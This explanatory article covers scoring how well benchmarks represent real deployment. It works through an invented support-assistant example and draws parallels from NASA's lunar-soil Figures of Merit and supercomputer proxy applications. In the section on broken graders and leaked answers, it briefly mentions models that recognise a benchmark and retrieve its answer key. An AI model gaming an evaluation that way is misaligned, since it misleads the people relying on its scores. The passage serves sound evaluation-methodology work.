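# Scoring how faithfully evaluation benchmarks represent deployment conditions

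## What is compared when a benchmark is scored for fidelity?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers, buyers and regulators use benchmarks to judge how an AI system will do with real customers, files and tools before they depend on it. The fidelity of a benchmark is the degree to which its conditions represent those of real use, and a fidelity score is that degree, for a given purpose, expressed as one or a few numbers. Planetary scientists, toxicologists and robot engineers also have to test on stand-ins, and they have worked on the same problem.

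A substitute is the benchmark, simulation or physical material that stands in for the target, the task or set of conditions the tester wants to learn about. For a product in daily use, the target includes a deployment distribution, which is the mix of requests, users, tools and settings the system meets and how often each occurs. Nobody can compare a benchmark with a whole deployment distribution, so the score is calculated against a reference, which is a sample or description of the target, such as ten thousand conversations logged in one month.

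A reference can itself represent the target poorly. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) scores test prompts against seed examples that stand for what real users would write, and it cautions that the realism scores depend on the quality of those seeds. Sampling directly from deployment would be better, but that is hard to do before the system is deployed. Without data on the target, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, compared 25 popular benchmarks with a neutral default, an even spread of difficulty from easiest to hardest. In ten of the 25, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale to match it, which suggests that many benchmarks weight some difficulties heavily. The comparison does not show whether the benchmarks match actual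 use.

### A support assistant and the wrong mix

Suppose a company must choose between two models for an assistant that handles customer messages. It sorts requests into two strata (non-overlapping groups), simple and complex. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Share of benchmark | Share of real use | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 80% | 40% | 90% | 80% |
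| Complex requests | 20% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Overall, on the benchmark | | | 82% | 78% |
| Overall, in real use | | | 66% | 74% |

Each overall figure is an average of the two success rates, weighted by the shares. For A on the benchmark, that is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82. A company that relies on the benchmark buys A, which is eight points worse in deployment, even though every item on the benchmark may be good.

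A scores 10 points higher on simple requests and 20 points lower on complex ones. If *c* is the share of complex requests, A's overall lead is 10 − 30*c* points, which reaches zero when a third of the requests are complex. The benchmark and real use fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so A leads on one and trails on the other. If A were better on both kinds of request, changing the mix could not reverse the ranking.

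Real models also change order from one subject to another. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) pooled 54 existing benchmarks, labelled the items by subject and skill, and tested 15 open-weight models on a selection of them. Between science questions and questions on art and sports, 29.5% of the model pairs changed order. These are the pairs whose winner could change if the balance between the two subjects shifted. Accuracy shifted less than in the invented case. Across four ways of drawing English test sets, a model's accuracy moved by 3.39 points on average and by 4.95 at most, which was still enough to affect a choice between close competitors. A different model came first on a test set built to resemble a legal chatbot's work than on a generic set.

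If only the mix of requests is wrong, the evaluator can correct the overall score by changing the weights. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends "exposure reweighting", which averages the benchmark's domain scores, weighting each by how often users encounter that domain. For A, this gives 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66, the true figure. The method works here because the example assumes that A does equally well on the benchmark's complex requests and on those that customers send. If real complex requests are longer, angrier or dependent on a slow billing system, the 50% is also wrong, and new weights will not correct it.

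### Level, direction and ranking

Whether a benchmark is accurate depends on what the company wants to learn from it. If it wants the level, meaning the success rate it will see in use, the benchmark is 16 points too high for A and four points too high for B. If it wants the ranking, the benchmark puts the wrong model first. It may also want the direction of change when a supplier updates a model. If a new version of A succeeded on 94% of simple requests and 44% of complex ones, its benchmark score would rise from 82% to 84% while its success rate in use would fall from 66% to 64%.

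Ranking is often the easiest of these to get right. A benchmark with 60% simple and 40% complex requests would give A 74% and B 76%, which ranks the models correctly but overstates A by eight points. In *Compass and certificate*, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo cites a well-known case from image recognition. When researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models stayed almost the same. He calls a score a compass if it gives direction, and a certificate if it has to justify trust in a level of performance. He is careful not to generalize too far from this case, because the new photographs were a harder sample from the same task and other disturbances do change rankings.

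One such disturbance is the route by which a tester reaches the model. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven systems through the programming interface (API) that developers use and through the chat website that the public uses. Accuracy was only 3.4 points higher through the API on average, but the mean rank correlation between the two routes across nine benchmarks was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A small distortion can reorder systems that are nearly tied. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, and the correlation was 0.11. On a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96.

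Sun and colleagues turn that observation into a guarantee, at least for mismatches in difficulty. They place every item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and compute the Wasserstein distance *W*, the average distance the benchmark's items would have to travel along the scale to reproduce the target's spread. Let *L* be the most by which the gap between two models can change per unit of difficulty. Then

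|gap on the benchmark − gap on the target| ≤ *L* × *W*,

and if the true gap is larger than *L* × *W*, the benchmark cannot reverse the order. Put simple requests at 0 and complex ones at 1. Two fifths of the benchmark's items must travel the whole scale, so *W* is 0.4. A's lead runs from +10 points to −20, so *L* is 30 and the bound is 12 points. The actual distortion, from a deficit of eight to a lead of four, is exactly 12. B's true lead of eight was too small to be safe. The inequality also works from the other side, which is more useful in practice: a lead of more than 12 points on the benchmark would have been certain to survive. The catch is *L*, which the company can estimate only by testing both models across the range of difficulty.

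OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, provides an example of comparing the direction of change. Before release, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and estimated how often these replies broke its content policies. OpenAI claims to predict direction only for large changes: it reports that earlier work of this kind could predict whether true rates would rise very significantly, but warns that the estimated levels sometimes carry significant biases.

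### Three families of score

A property-similarity score compares measured features of the substitute and the target. It requires the least information about the target, because a description is enough and no record of how any system performed there is needed. For instance, the company can compute a total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in shares) of 0.4 if all it knows about its requests is that 40% are simple. The weakness is that somebody must choose the features. A benchmark could have the right share of complex requests but the wrong languages, and a score based only on complexity would not reflect the mismatch.

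With an indistinguishability score, a human or machine judge decides what to compare, and the score is how often the judge fails to tell benchmark items from real deployment items. This requires deployment items, such as logged requests or transcripts, recorded in enough detail to compare. OpenAI ran such a test on a simulator that supplies tool responses when a coding agent replays old work. A language model asked to tell the real record from the simulated one was right 52.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

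The score depends on how the evaluator presents the items. Suppose the support company shows its judge one request at a time, half from the benchmark and half from the logs. A judge who knows the two mixes can call every simple request "benchmark" and every complex one "real" and be right 70% of the time, even if each benchmark request is realistic on its own. If the company instead shows pairs from the same stratum, the same judge can only guess, and the benchmark gets a perfect score even though its mix is wrong.

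Predictive agreement is how well results on the substitute forecast results on the target, in level, direction or ranking. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the psychologists' term for it, predictive criterion validity. It is the most demanding comparison because it requires running systems in the target conditions and measuring their performance, and a ranking requires several systems. In the example, it needs the 66% and 74% figures. A company that has those figures already knows which of the two models to buy, so the comparison is useful for predicting how the next model will perform, assuming it behaves like the earlier ones.

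Kvavilashvili and Ellis made a similar distinction about ecological validity in their review of the long dispute over laboratory versus real-life research on memory. They found that it has two closely related aspects, representativeness and generalizability. Property similarity and indistinguishability are ways to measure representativeness, and predictive agreement measures generalizability. A benchmark can generalize without being representative. The one with 40% complex requests, for example, misrepresents real use but still ranks the two models correctly.

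### Ecological, construct and external validity

Much of the literature discusses fidelity under the name "ecological validity", which now means how far a test resembles real-world settings and predicts behaviour there. Construct validity is broader. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or safety. External validity concerns whether a result from one group under one set of conditions holds for other people, tasks and situations, including ones that are not real deployments.

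The psychologist Mark Schmuckler proposed in 2001 that researchers assess ecological validity on separate dimensions, and Wang and colleagues adapt them to AI as content, task and context. For the support assistant, content is what customers write, including the mix of simple and complex requests. Task is what the system has to do with a request, which might be to draft a reply for an employee or to settle the refund itself. Context is everything around the exchange: the operator's standing instructions, the tools, the interface. The running example gets only the content wrong. The comparison of API and website kept content and task fixed and varied the context, and that alone reversed some pairs. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API and lost to it by 90.8% to 93.9% on the website. (The researchers could not confirm that identical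 versions ran behind both routes, so part of the gap may lie in the models.)

Context is the easiest dimension for evaluators to leave undescribed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that evaluators report, with each result, how closely the test matched the deployment in its tools, data, policies, access permissions, response times, failure conditions and population, along with any known differences. It also notes that tests inside a bank's own systems match deployment best but can't be compared across banks, while a standard environment allows comparison but leaves doubt about whether the results transfer.

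In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) complain that researchers in psychology use "ecological validity" to dismiss experiments without stating what they mean by it or how they judged it. They prefer the psychologist Egon Brunswik's older idea of representative design, in which the researcher first specifies the conditions to which the findings should apply and then how the experiment represents them. Few AI benchmarks follow that order. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% took their items only from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

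### Fidelity for which purpose?

Observing small children in a laboratory room is a good way to learn how they react to a strange situation, but a poor way to learn how they behave at home. Holleman and colleagues take this example from the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, and much the same applies to benchmarks. If the support company wants to collect A's failures and study them, it should test on complex requests alone, because a hundred of them will yield about 50 failures, compared with 34 in a hundred requests from real use and 18 in a hundred on the original benchmark. It would misuse the test if it then reported that A fails half the time in real use.

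OpenAI publishes both kinds of figure for the same model. On a set of difficult conversations, chosen because earlier models handled them badly, GPT-5.5 avoided disallowed harassment in 82.2% of cases and failed to in the other 17.8%. On traffic that resembles ordinary use, OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate the harassment policy. The units differ somewhat, but the first failure rate is roughly three hundred times the second, and OpenAI cautions that error rates on the hard set are "not representative of average production traffic". Ordinary traffic is also a poor test of hard cases, because ten thousand turns would contain only about six violations, too few to show whether a new model handles such cases any better.

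*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) makes the general point that a measurement supports an inference only together with assumptions, and that validity belongs to the inference rather than to the measurement. The benchmark scores of 82% for A and 78% for B may be accurate, but to infer that A will serve these customers better, the company must also assume, for example, that fewer than a third of their requests are complex. A fidelity score is one way to find out that this assumption is false here.

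### Broken graders and leaked answers

A benchmark can have high fidelity and still fail to measure what it is meant to measure. Suppose the company rebuilds its test from its own logs, with 40% simple and 60% complex requests in the customers' own words, but uses an automatic grader that passes any reply containing an apology. The scores would not show whether the model handled the requests well. Leaked answers also distort scores. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that when a model recognises a benchmark and retrieves its answer key, the score comes to reflect web research and exploitation of the test. This is a failure of construct validity, and it can happen even when the tasks are realistic in every detail.

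Better sampling can correct an unrepresentative mix of requests, but a bad grader has to be repaired separately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* therefore treats the match with deployment separately from protecting answers and testing scorers against manipulation. Scores based on the property similarity or indistinguishability of the requests do not detect a faulty grader. A faulty grader does usually lower predictive agreement, so a benchmark that forecasts real results badly may have unrealistic tasks, or realistic tasks and a grader that is easily fooled.

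## How is a score computed from measured properties?

To compute a property-similarity score, the evaluator chooses properties, measures them in both the substitute and the reference, puts the measurements on a common scale, compares them, and reports the result with the name of the reference. NASA's Figures of Merit, which score from 0 to 1 how closely an artificial lunar soil matches a real one, follow these steps. Their formulas and data are published, so readers can redo some of the calculations with a pocket calculator.

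Engineers who build drills, excavators or oxygen plants for the Moon need soil to test them on. In *Quantitative Technique for Comparing Simulant Materials Through Figures of Merit*, Rickman, Hoelzer and colleagues expect laboratory scientists to need kilograms of it and engineers to need metric tons. Real lunar soil is too scarce and expensive for that, so manufacturers crush and blend terrestrial rock into substitutes called simulants. Buyers have to decide which one is close enough to the real thing. In *Figures of Merit Software*, the manual for the program that scores simulants, Hoelzer, Fourroux and colleagues (2011) consider expert opinion without quantifiable criteria a very poor basis for engineering decisions, and recall lunar geologists arguing in public over whether a given simulant was good.

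### Four properties out of thirty-six

A 2005 attempt to list the properties that users might want in a simulant produced 36. Rickman, one of the scheme's designers, says in the talk *The Art of Simplification* (2023) that even this short list is far more than any producer can deal with. Most of the 36 would not help a producer design a simulant. For example, an engineer may care how steeply a pile of soil can stand before it slides, but nobody can work backwards from that angle to a recipe of minerals and grain sizes.

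*Lunar Regolith Simulant User's Guide* (Schrader, Rickman and colleagues, 2010) gives four criteria for selecting a property. It must be definable, which many characteristics of soil are not. It must be measurable at reasonable cost and speed, with results that other laboratories can reproduce. It must be useful, meaning that it correlates with something that matters when people use the simulant. Finally, it should be primary rather than derived. A soil's minerals are primary, for example, while its behaviour in a furnace follows from them. The four properties that met these criteria were composition, particle size distribution, particle shape distribution and bulk density.

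Rickman defends the preference for primary properties with a thought experiment. If someone copied a sample of lunar soil down to the smallest detail, the copy would perform exactly like the original in every test, including tests nobody has run on lunar soil. A perfect copy is impossible, so the practical question is how close a simulant comes.

The argument is sound for a perfect copy but weaker for a partial one. A simulant that closely matches lunar soil on four properties may still fail a test that depends on a fifth. Rickman identifies texture as the missing property, meaning how minerals, glass and voids fit together inside a particle. Under a microscope, texture is the most obvious difference between lunar soil and anything found naturally on Earth, whereas lunar composition, size, shape and density are largely within terrestrial norms. The scores omit texture because geologists have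 no accepted way to express it as a number and no machine to measure it. Rickman still thinks the other four properties give users a very good idea of similarity for many applications, and probably for most.

### Composition as overlap

To score composition, an analyst sorts the particles of both materials into types and records each type's share. Let *r* be a type's share of the reference, *s* its share of the simulant and *w* a weight for its importance. Hoelzer and colleagues define the score, summing over all types, as

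FoM = 1 − Σ *w*|*r* − *s*| ÷ (Σ *wr* + Σ *ws*).

The denominator normalises the result to between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (a perfect match). The program's designers set the weights, and users cannot change them.

With equal weights, the formula simplifies to 1 minus the total variation distance, because each set of shares adds up to 1 and the denominator is therefore 2. Adding up the smaller share for each type gives the same score, since the difference between two shares is their sum minus twice the smaller one. Hoelzer and colleagues describe the result as the fraction of material that is the same in both.

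The 2010 guide contains enough data to try this calculation. Its reference is soil from an Apollo 16 core, which astronauts collected by driving a tube into the ground. NU-LHT-1M is a simulant of the Moon's pale highlands.

| Particle type | Apollo core (%) | NU-LHT-1M (%) | Smaller share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agglutinates (fragments welded together by glass) | 32.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| Rock fragments | 31.1 | 0 | 0 |
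| Plagioclase (a pale mineral) | 23.3 | 38.8 | 23.3 |
| Glass | 8.9 | 22.4 | 8.9 |
| Orthopyroxene | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Clinopyroxene | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Olivine | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |
| All others | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Overlap | | | 65.1 |

An overlap of 65.1% gives a score of 0.65, which is the figure Schrader and colleagues published. The same calculation gives their scores of 0.55 for NU-LHT-2M, a later version with too much plagioclase and olivine, and 0.33 for JSC-1, a basaltic simulant. JSC-1 is 90.9% rock fragments, but only 31.1 percentage points of that count toward the overlap, because rock fragments make up only 31.1% of the core.

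The overlap is only part of the algorithm, so getting the official score requires running the official software. The overlap alone gives 0.32 for a simulant called OB-1, against a published 0.28, and 0.35 for JSC-1AF, against a published 0.43. The software also accounts for the chemistry of the plagioclase, which is richer in calcium on the Moon than in almost any terrestrial rock, and its internal weights may differ from one type to another.

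Even so, the overlap explains most of OB-1's poor result. Rock fragments and agglutinates make up 63.6% of the core, and OB-1 contains neither, so its overlap could not exceed 36.4% however well its makers matched everything else.

### Size, and the choice of reference

Particle size is continuous, so the analyst first divides the range into bins and records the share of material in each. The calculation is the same as for composition, except that it allows for bins of different widths. If the two distributions differ by more than a maximum that the designers have set, the score is 0.

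A simulant's score can depend heavily on the reference it is compared with. Schrader and colleagues scored JSC-1AF, a simulant of lunar dust, at 0.06 on particle size against a whole core sample and at 0.60 against only the part of the core finer than 90 micrometres. The first score is lower because the whole core contains coarse grains that the makers of a dust simulant leave out on purpose, and the comparison counts their absence as a mismatch. The 0.60 is the relevant score for testing whether dust will clog a seal, while the 0.06 is relevant to digging a trench.

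Most other simulants contain no particles larger than about a millimetre, so the guide also scores them against the part of the core below that size. The scores for four of them are as follows.

| Simulant | How the simulant was measured | Against the whole core | Against the core below 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NU-LHT-1M | Images of sectioned grains | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| | Dry sieve | 0.26 | 0.75 |
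| | Laser | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| NU-LHT-2M | Images of sectioned grains | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| | Laser | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| JSC-1A | Images of sectioned grains | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| | Dry sieve | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| | Laser | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Chenobi | Dry sieve and laser | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Measured by sieve, Chenobi scores 0.77 against the whole core and JSC-1A scores 0.35. When the coarse grains are removed from the reference, JSC-1A leads by a point, so almost all of Chenobi's advantage came from coarse grains that JSC-1A lacks.

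The one-millimetre limit has no basis in lunar geology. Rickman traces it to the way manufacturers made JSC-1 and to a misreading of a 2003 paper on the sizes of lunar grains. He says that producers similarly make only one shape of size distribution because users ask for it, and users ask for it because it is what producers make. A high score against the truncated core therefore shows agreement with the one-millimetre convention as well as with the Moon.

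The measuring method affects the score about as much. NU-LHT-2M scores 0.48 when grain size is measured from images and 0.82 when it is measured with a laser. For the images, a technician sets the grains in a mount and polishes it flat, which cuts through the grains. The cut seldom passes through a grain at its widest point, so grains look smaller than they are. The laser method introduces a different mismatch, because it reports shares by volume while the lunar data are by weight.

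Schrader and colleagues advise comparing simulants only within one method, where any bias should affect all of them alike. This is sensible, but whether NU-LHT-1M or NU-LHT-2M is more like lunar soil still depends on the method. NU-LHT-1M scores higher when measured from images (0.58 to 0.48), and NU-LHT-2M scores higher when measured by laser (0.82 to 0.64). Different laboratories made the two laser measurements, which may explain part of that gap.

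### An Apollo core stands for the pole

In 2010 NASA planned an outpost near one of the Moon's poles, but nobody had brought back soil from there. Schrader and colleagues chose highlands soil as the best approximation "to the best of current knowledge", and used a core from the Apollo 16 site. They preferred a core to a surface scoop because a core includes deeper soil, which sunlight, particles and small impacts have altered less. This core, about 60 centimetres long, was complete, intact and reasonably well studied.

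Schrader and colleagues scored against a description they had assembled from several sources, not a physical soil sample. Two earlier studies had counted particle types in samples along the core, but only for grains between 20 and 500 micrometres. About a fifth of most lunar soil by weight is finer than that, and the composition score excludes it for lack of data. This omission could matter a good deal to someone studying how dust affects the lungs. The earlier counts also combined the two pyroxenes, so Schrader and colleagues split them using a ratio from their own electron-microscope measurements. That estimate hardly matters, since pyroxenes make up less than 4% of the core.

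Rickman, Hoelzer and colleagues allow the reference to be a predicted material rather than an existing one, so planners can describe the soil they expect at a landing site and look for the closest simulant. The score can then be only as accurate as the prediction, as with any stand-in reference for an unknown target.

The choice of reference also determines who can use the results. JSC-1's composition score is low when compared with the highlands, but Schrader and colleagues point out that a simulant may suit the titanium-rich soils of the Moon's dark plains and still score poorly against the highlands.

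### From score to use

Hoelzer and colleagues state that the software does not determine whether a simulant suits a particular purpose. The guide has a separate "fit-to-use matrix" for that, a table of simulants against uses: excavation, drilling, abrasion, oxygen production and studies of human health. Each cell gives a verdict, such as "recommended with reservations", and the reason for it.

The recommendations do not follow the composition scores. OB-1 has the lowest score, 0.28, but is among the "most recommended" simulants for drilling and abrasion because it has good coarse grains and the authors expect its minerals and glass to be about as abrasive as lunar soil. They advise against it for oxygen production because its iron-rich glass would probably yield unrealistically large amounts of oxygen for the energy put in.

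NU-LHT-2M scores ten points below NU-LHT-1M on composition, yet the guide ranks it higher for oxygen production. One difference is that its makers added phosphates and sulfides, which occur in lunar soil and might damage the equipment. These make up less than half a percent of the particles, so they barely affect the composition score, but a test of an oxygen plant isn't realistic without them.

Rickman describes a case in which even smaller traces mattered. In 2008, Lockheed Martin's high-temperature oxygen equipment was being damaged when an unknown greenish liquid appeared. The liquid contained hydrochloric and hydrofluoric acid, formed from chlorine and fluorine in the lunar soil simulant, JSC-1A, at tens to hundreds of parts per million. The simulant was behaving as lunar soil would, so the test had exposed a real fault in the equipment. A constituent at 100 parts per million can change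 an equal-weight overlap by at most 0.0001. If the producer had happened to use rock without those traces, the composition score would have been practically the same, but the test would not have revealed the fault.

The matrix includes judgments that its authors call "necessarily speculative", because they made them without direct measurements of the behaviour in question. They also warn twice that neither the scores nor the matrix should replace consultation with experts, and they list names and telephone numbers to call. This advice is compatible with the scores' original purpose, which was to remedy unquantified expert opinion. Scoring requires experts to state what they are comparing, but their knowledge is still needed to judge which differences will affect a given test.

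NASA had no record connecting scores with outcomes. In *A Functional Comparison of Lunar Regoliths and Their Simulants*, Rickman, Edmunson and McLemore hoped that data from users would eventually make the scores predictive. In 2023, Rickman still said the relative importance of each property to a specific test was largely unknown. Without that knowledge, an engineer can't say how much more a simulant scoring 0.7 reveals about drill wear than one scoring 0.5.

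### A standard, and better data on shape

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) turned the Figures of Merit into an international standard, ISO 10788, *Space systems — Lunar simulants*, which it published in May 2014 and confirmed in 2025. In the introduction, ISO describes composition, size, shape and density as the minimum set of properties for uses such as comparative testing and civil engineering, so other properties can be added.

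Much of the value of such a standard is in its reporting rules. An earlier draft, ISO's *Space systems — Lunar simulants* (2012), required producers to state a simulant's scores against a single baseline and to calculate a complete new set for any further baseline, so a producer could not quote a size score against one core and a composition score against another. The draft also required scores to be recalculated whenever someone re-used a batch, and impurities to be stated as a percentage of mass. Because instruments disagree, it prescribed one for each size range: sieves for particles from 75 micrometres to 4 centimetres, optical imaging from 1 to 100 micrometres, and aerosol dispersion below 2 micrometres. A common method makes scores comparable but does not remove any bias in the method.

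The 2010 guide gives no shape scores because the definitions were unfinished and comparable lunar data did not exist. Rickman says manufacturers could not measure shape, so users did not ask for it, and manufacturers therefore saw no reason to learn how. For *Measurement of the three-dimensional shape and size distribution of 17 lunar regolith simulants* (2025), Garboczi, Debay and colleagues built a database of more than 1.1 million particles for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They used size and shape Figures of Merit to compare the 17 simulants with each other, and compared the simulants' shapes with soil from Apollo 11 and Apollo 14.

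Better measurement can overturn what practitioners assume. Rickman mentions work that found at least one simulant, NU-LHT-4M, to be more angular overall than the Apollo samples it was compared with, contrary to a common impression.

### The same steps for a benchmark

Suppose the company with the support assistant wants a Figure of Merit for its benchmark and uses NASA's criteria to choose properties. Complexity is useful but needs a definition, so the company counts a request as complex if answering it takes more than one internal system. Language and length are primary because the company can measure them from the requests without running a model. A model's success rate is derived because it depends on both the requests and the model. Some properties, like texture, will be hard to count. For example, two sets of conversations can have the same mix of topics and lengths but differ in how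 much a customer's fourth message depends on the first.

The company then measures the benchmark and its usage logs, and it needs to use the same method for both. If 20% of requests are complex in the benchmark and 60% are in real use, the overlap score is 0.6. Suppose employees label the benchmark by hand, but an automatic classifier labels the logs and mistakes a quarter of the complex requests for simple ones. The logs then appear to be 55% simple and 45% complex, and the score rises to 0.75 even though the benchmark is no better.

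The company normalises the counts by turning them into shares, so that it can compare 500 benchmark items with ten thousand logged conversations. It also has to decide how finely to divide the items and conversations into categories, just as one chooses bins for grain sizes. If refunds are 10% of real requests, technical faults are 50%, and all of the benchmark's complex items are refunds, then separating refunds from faults lowers the overlap from 0.6 to 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5, because the surplus of refunds no longer makes up for the missing faults. Splitting a category can lower an equal-weight overlap or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so a benchmark can score higher simply because its owner used fewer categories.

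The comparison also needs a reference that fits the decision. A benchmark containing only refund requests would score 0.1 against all traffic and 1 against refund traffic, much as JSC-1AF scores badly against soil and reasonably well against dust. A team testing a refund tool needs the comparison with refunds, while a company about to launch the whole assistant needs the comparison with all traffic.

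The company could follow the ISO draft's reporting rules with little change. It would give a separate score for each property, name the month of logs and the labelling method, and state what share of the benchmark consists of requests that customers never send. Like NASA's matrix, its report would also list the uses that the benchmark can support, which might include collecting failures on refunds but not forecasting the overall success rate. The company would recalculate the scores whenever it edits the benchmark or its customers change, because a month of logs, unlike an Apollo core, goes out of date.

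## Which properties should count?

Engineers who design and buy supercomputers need to know how well a machine will run large scientific programs. Those programs are hard to install and slow to run, and export controls restrict access to some. Engineers therefore test machines with proxy applications, small programs that each imitate one large program, called the parent. The proxy is the substitute and the parent is the target. A bad proxy could lead a manufacturer to redesign a processor to remove a bottleneck that the parent never had.

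NASA limited its Figures of Merit for lunar soil to four properties. Researchers at the US national laboratories also began with a short list. They later measured nearly everything a processor can count, and then had to work out which counts to discard.

### Equal running times, different work

*Proxy or Imposter* (Aaziz, Cook and colleagues, 2019) compared QMCPACK, which calculates how electrons behave in materials, with its proxy, miniQMC. On the same 256-atom problem, miniQMC took 1,551 seconds and QMCPACK took 1,612. Both spent a little over 70% of that time in the same routine, or kernel. On those two properties, miniQMC looks like an excellent proxy.

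Hardware counters in the processor also record events such as instructions executed and failed attempts to find data in a cache (a small, fast memory close to the processor core). They recorded 4.7 trillion instructions for miniQMC and 2.2 trillion for QMCPACK. In the main kernel, QMCPACK failed to find its data in the nearest cache 87 times per thousand instructions, and miniQMC about three times. Vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, did 65% of QMCPACK's double-precision arithmetic and 21% of miniQMC's. The running times were close only because these differences largely cancelled out, which might not happen on a processor with a different cache.

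Aaziz and colleagues rated 18 characteristics and found that miniQMC matched its parent on five, partly matched on six and failed on seven. The five matches included the main bottleneck, as both programs spent much of their time waiting for main memory. They concluded that miniQMC is a good proxy only in certain cases. An engineer could reasonably use it to study main memory speed, but not the design of the nearest cache.

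A year earlier, Aaziz, Cook and colleagues had studied four other pairs in *A Methodology for Characterizing the Correspondence Between Real and Proxy Applications*, using a short list of metrics such as instructions per cycle, cache misses and the mix of instruction types. They ran each program five times, combined correlated metrics into a few summary variables (principal components), and used an algorithm to group the runs by similarity. On one generation of Intel processor, the algorithm grouped three of the four proxies with their parents, and the fourth joined its parent at the next level of grouping. On an older generation, the cosmology program HACC and its proxy SWFFT dropped from the second most similar pair to the least similar. When the researchers pooled the data from both processors, the molecular dynamics program LAMMPS and its proxy ExaMiniMD joined only when the algorithm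 merged everything into a single group.

The same study shows how a badly chosen property can make a substitute look worse than it may be. The researchers compared how the programs' parallel processes communicate by recording which communication routines each program called and how often. They describe the pairs as similar in communication in the abstract but report almost no similarity in the conclusion, because most proxies use different routines from their parents. Two programs can send the same data between the same processors through different routines, so the researchers proposed measuring the pattern of communication instead.

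### A fingerprint of 700 counts

Choosing metrics by hand can bias the result, so Richards, Aaziz and colleagues collected nearly every performance counter that gave plausible and stable readings for *Quantitative Performance Assessment of Proxy Apps and Parents* (2021). They compared about 20 programs on two machines, one with Intel processors and one with IBM processors.

A program's fingerprint on one machine is a list of about 700 numbers. To build it, the researchers ran the program as 128 parallel processes and averaged each event count across them. A processor can track only a few events at once, and accuracy suffered beyond about 35 per run, so a complete fingerprint took many runs. They then divided every count by the number of processor cycles, so that all were in events per cycle.

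To compare two fingerprints *x* and *y*, they treated each as an arrow in a space with 700 dimensions and measured the angle θ between the arrows. The cosine similarity is

cos θ = Σ *xᵢyᵢ* ÷ (‖*x*‖ × ‖*y*‖),

where ‖*x*‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Counts are never negative, so the cosine runs from 1 (an angle of 0°, the same direction) to 0 (an angle of 90°, nothing in common).

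Suppose there are only two counters. Programs with counts of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16°. For (1, 2) and (10, 20), the sum of products and the product of the lengths are both 50, so the similarity is exactly 1, even though every count in the second program is ten times larger.

Dividing by cycles already removes the effect of running time, so a proxy that runs for minutes can be compared with a parent that runs for hours without ignoring size as well. The cosine also ignores how much a program gets done in each cycle, which matters a great deal to someone buying a computer. A program that did a tenth as much of everything per cycle would look identical. In practice, a slow program would also record more cycles spent waiting, so its fingerprint would differ somewhat, but the angle does not measure speed directly.

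On the Intel machine, the angles between proxy and parent ranged from 1° for miniVite and Vite, which find communities in networks, to 60° for XSBench and OpenMC, which simulate neutrons. XSBench reproduces only the part of the simulation that looks up values in large tables. OpenMC runs the whole simulation, so the processor can probably do other work while it waits for memory.

Richards and colleagues also joined each program's Intel and IBM fingerprints into a single list. The second column of numbers below comes from the same matrix of angles and gives the parent's distance from the nearest program other than its own proxy.

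| Parent and its field | Proxy | Angle to proxy | Angle to nearest other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICSAR (plasma) | PICSARlite | 2° | 18° |
| Nek5000 (fluid flow) | Nekbone | 5° | 18° |
| Vite (networks) | miniVite | 9° | 17° |
| LAMMPS (molecules) | ExaMiniMD | 13° | 14° |
| SW4 (earthquakes) | SW4lite | 13° | 14° |
| QMCPACK (electrons) | miniQMC | 15° | 31° |
| HACC (cosmology) | SWFFT | 21° | 13° |
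| OpenMC (neutrons) | XSBench | 58° | 9° |

Ten other programs, including models of earthquakes and molecules, are closer to HACC than its proxy, SWFFT, is. By contrast, QMCPACK is 15° from its proxy, and no other program is within 30° of QMCPACK. An angle is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far apart unrelated programs usually are.

The first results on graphics processors (GPUs) were stranger. LAMMPS was 33° from its own proxy but only 5° from Laghos, a proxy for programs that simulate shock waves, and SW4 was 53° from its proxy, SW4lite. Richards and colleagues call these results very initial because they used a single GPU and a little over 100 events.

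### When extra properties make programs look alike

Extraneous and redundant counts can corrupt a cosine similarity score unless they are close to zero in every program, in which case they add almost nothing to the sums. Richards and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that cosine similarity is "mathematically forgiving" of such counts and that researchers can collect everything without corrupting the result.

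Two programs with fingerprints (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) differ on the first two counters and agree on the third, so the cosine is 0.5 and the angle is 60°. If the processor had nine counters that all recorded the third event under different names, the cosine would rise to 0.9 and the angle would shrink to 26°, although the extra counters add no information about either program. Duplicating the first two counters would instead increase the angle.

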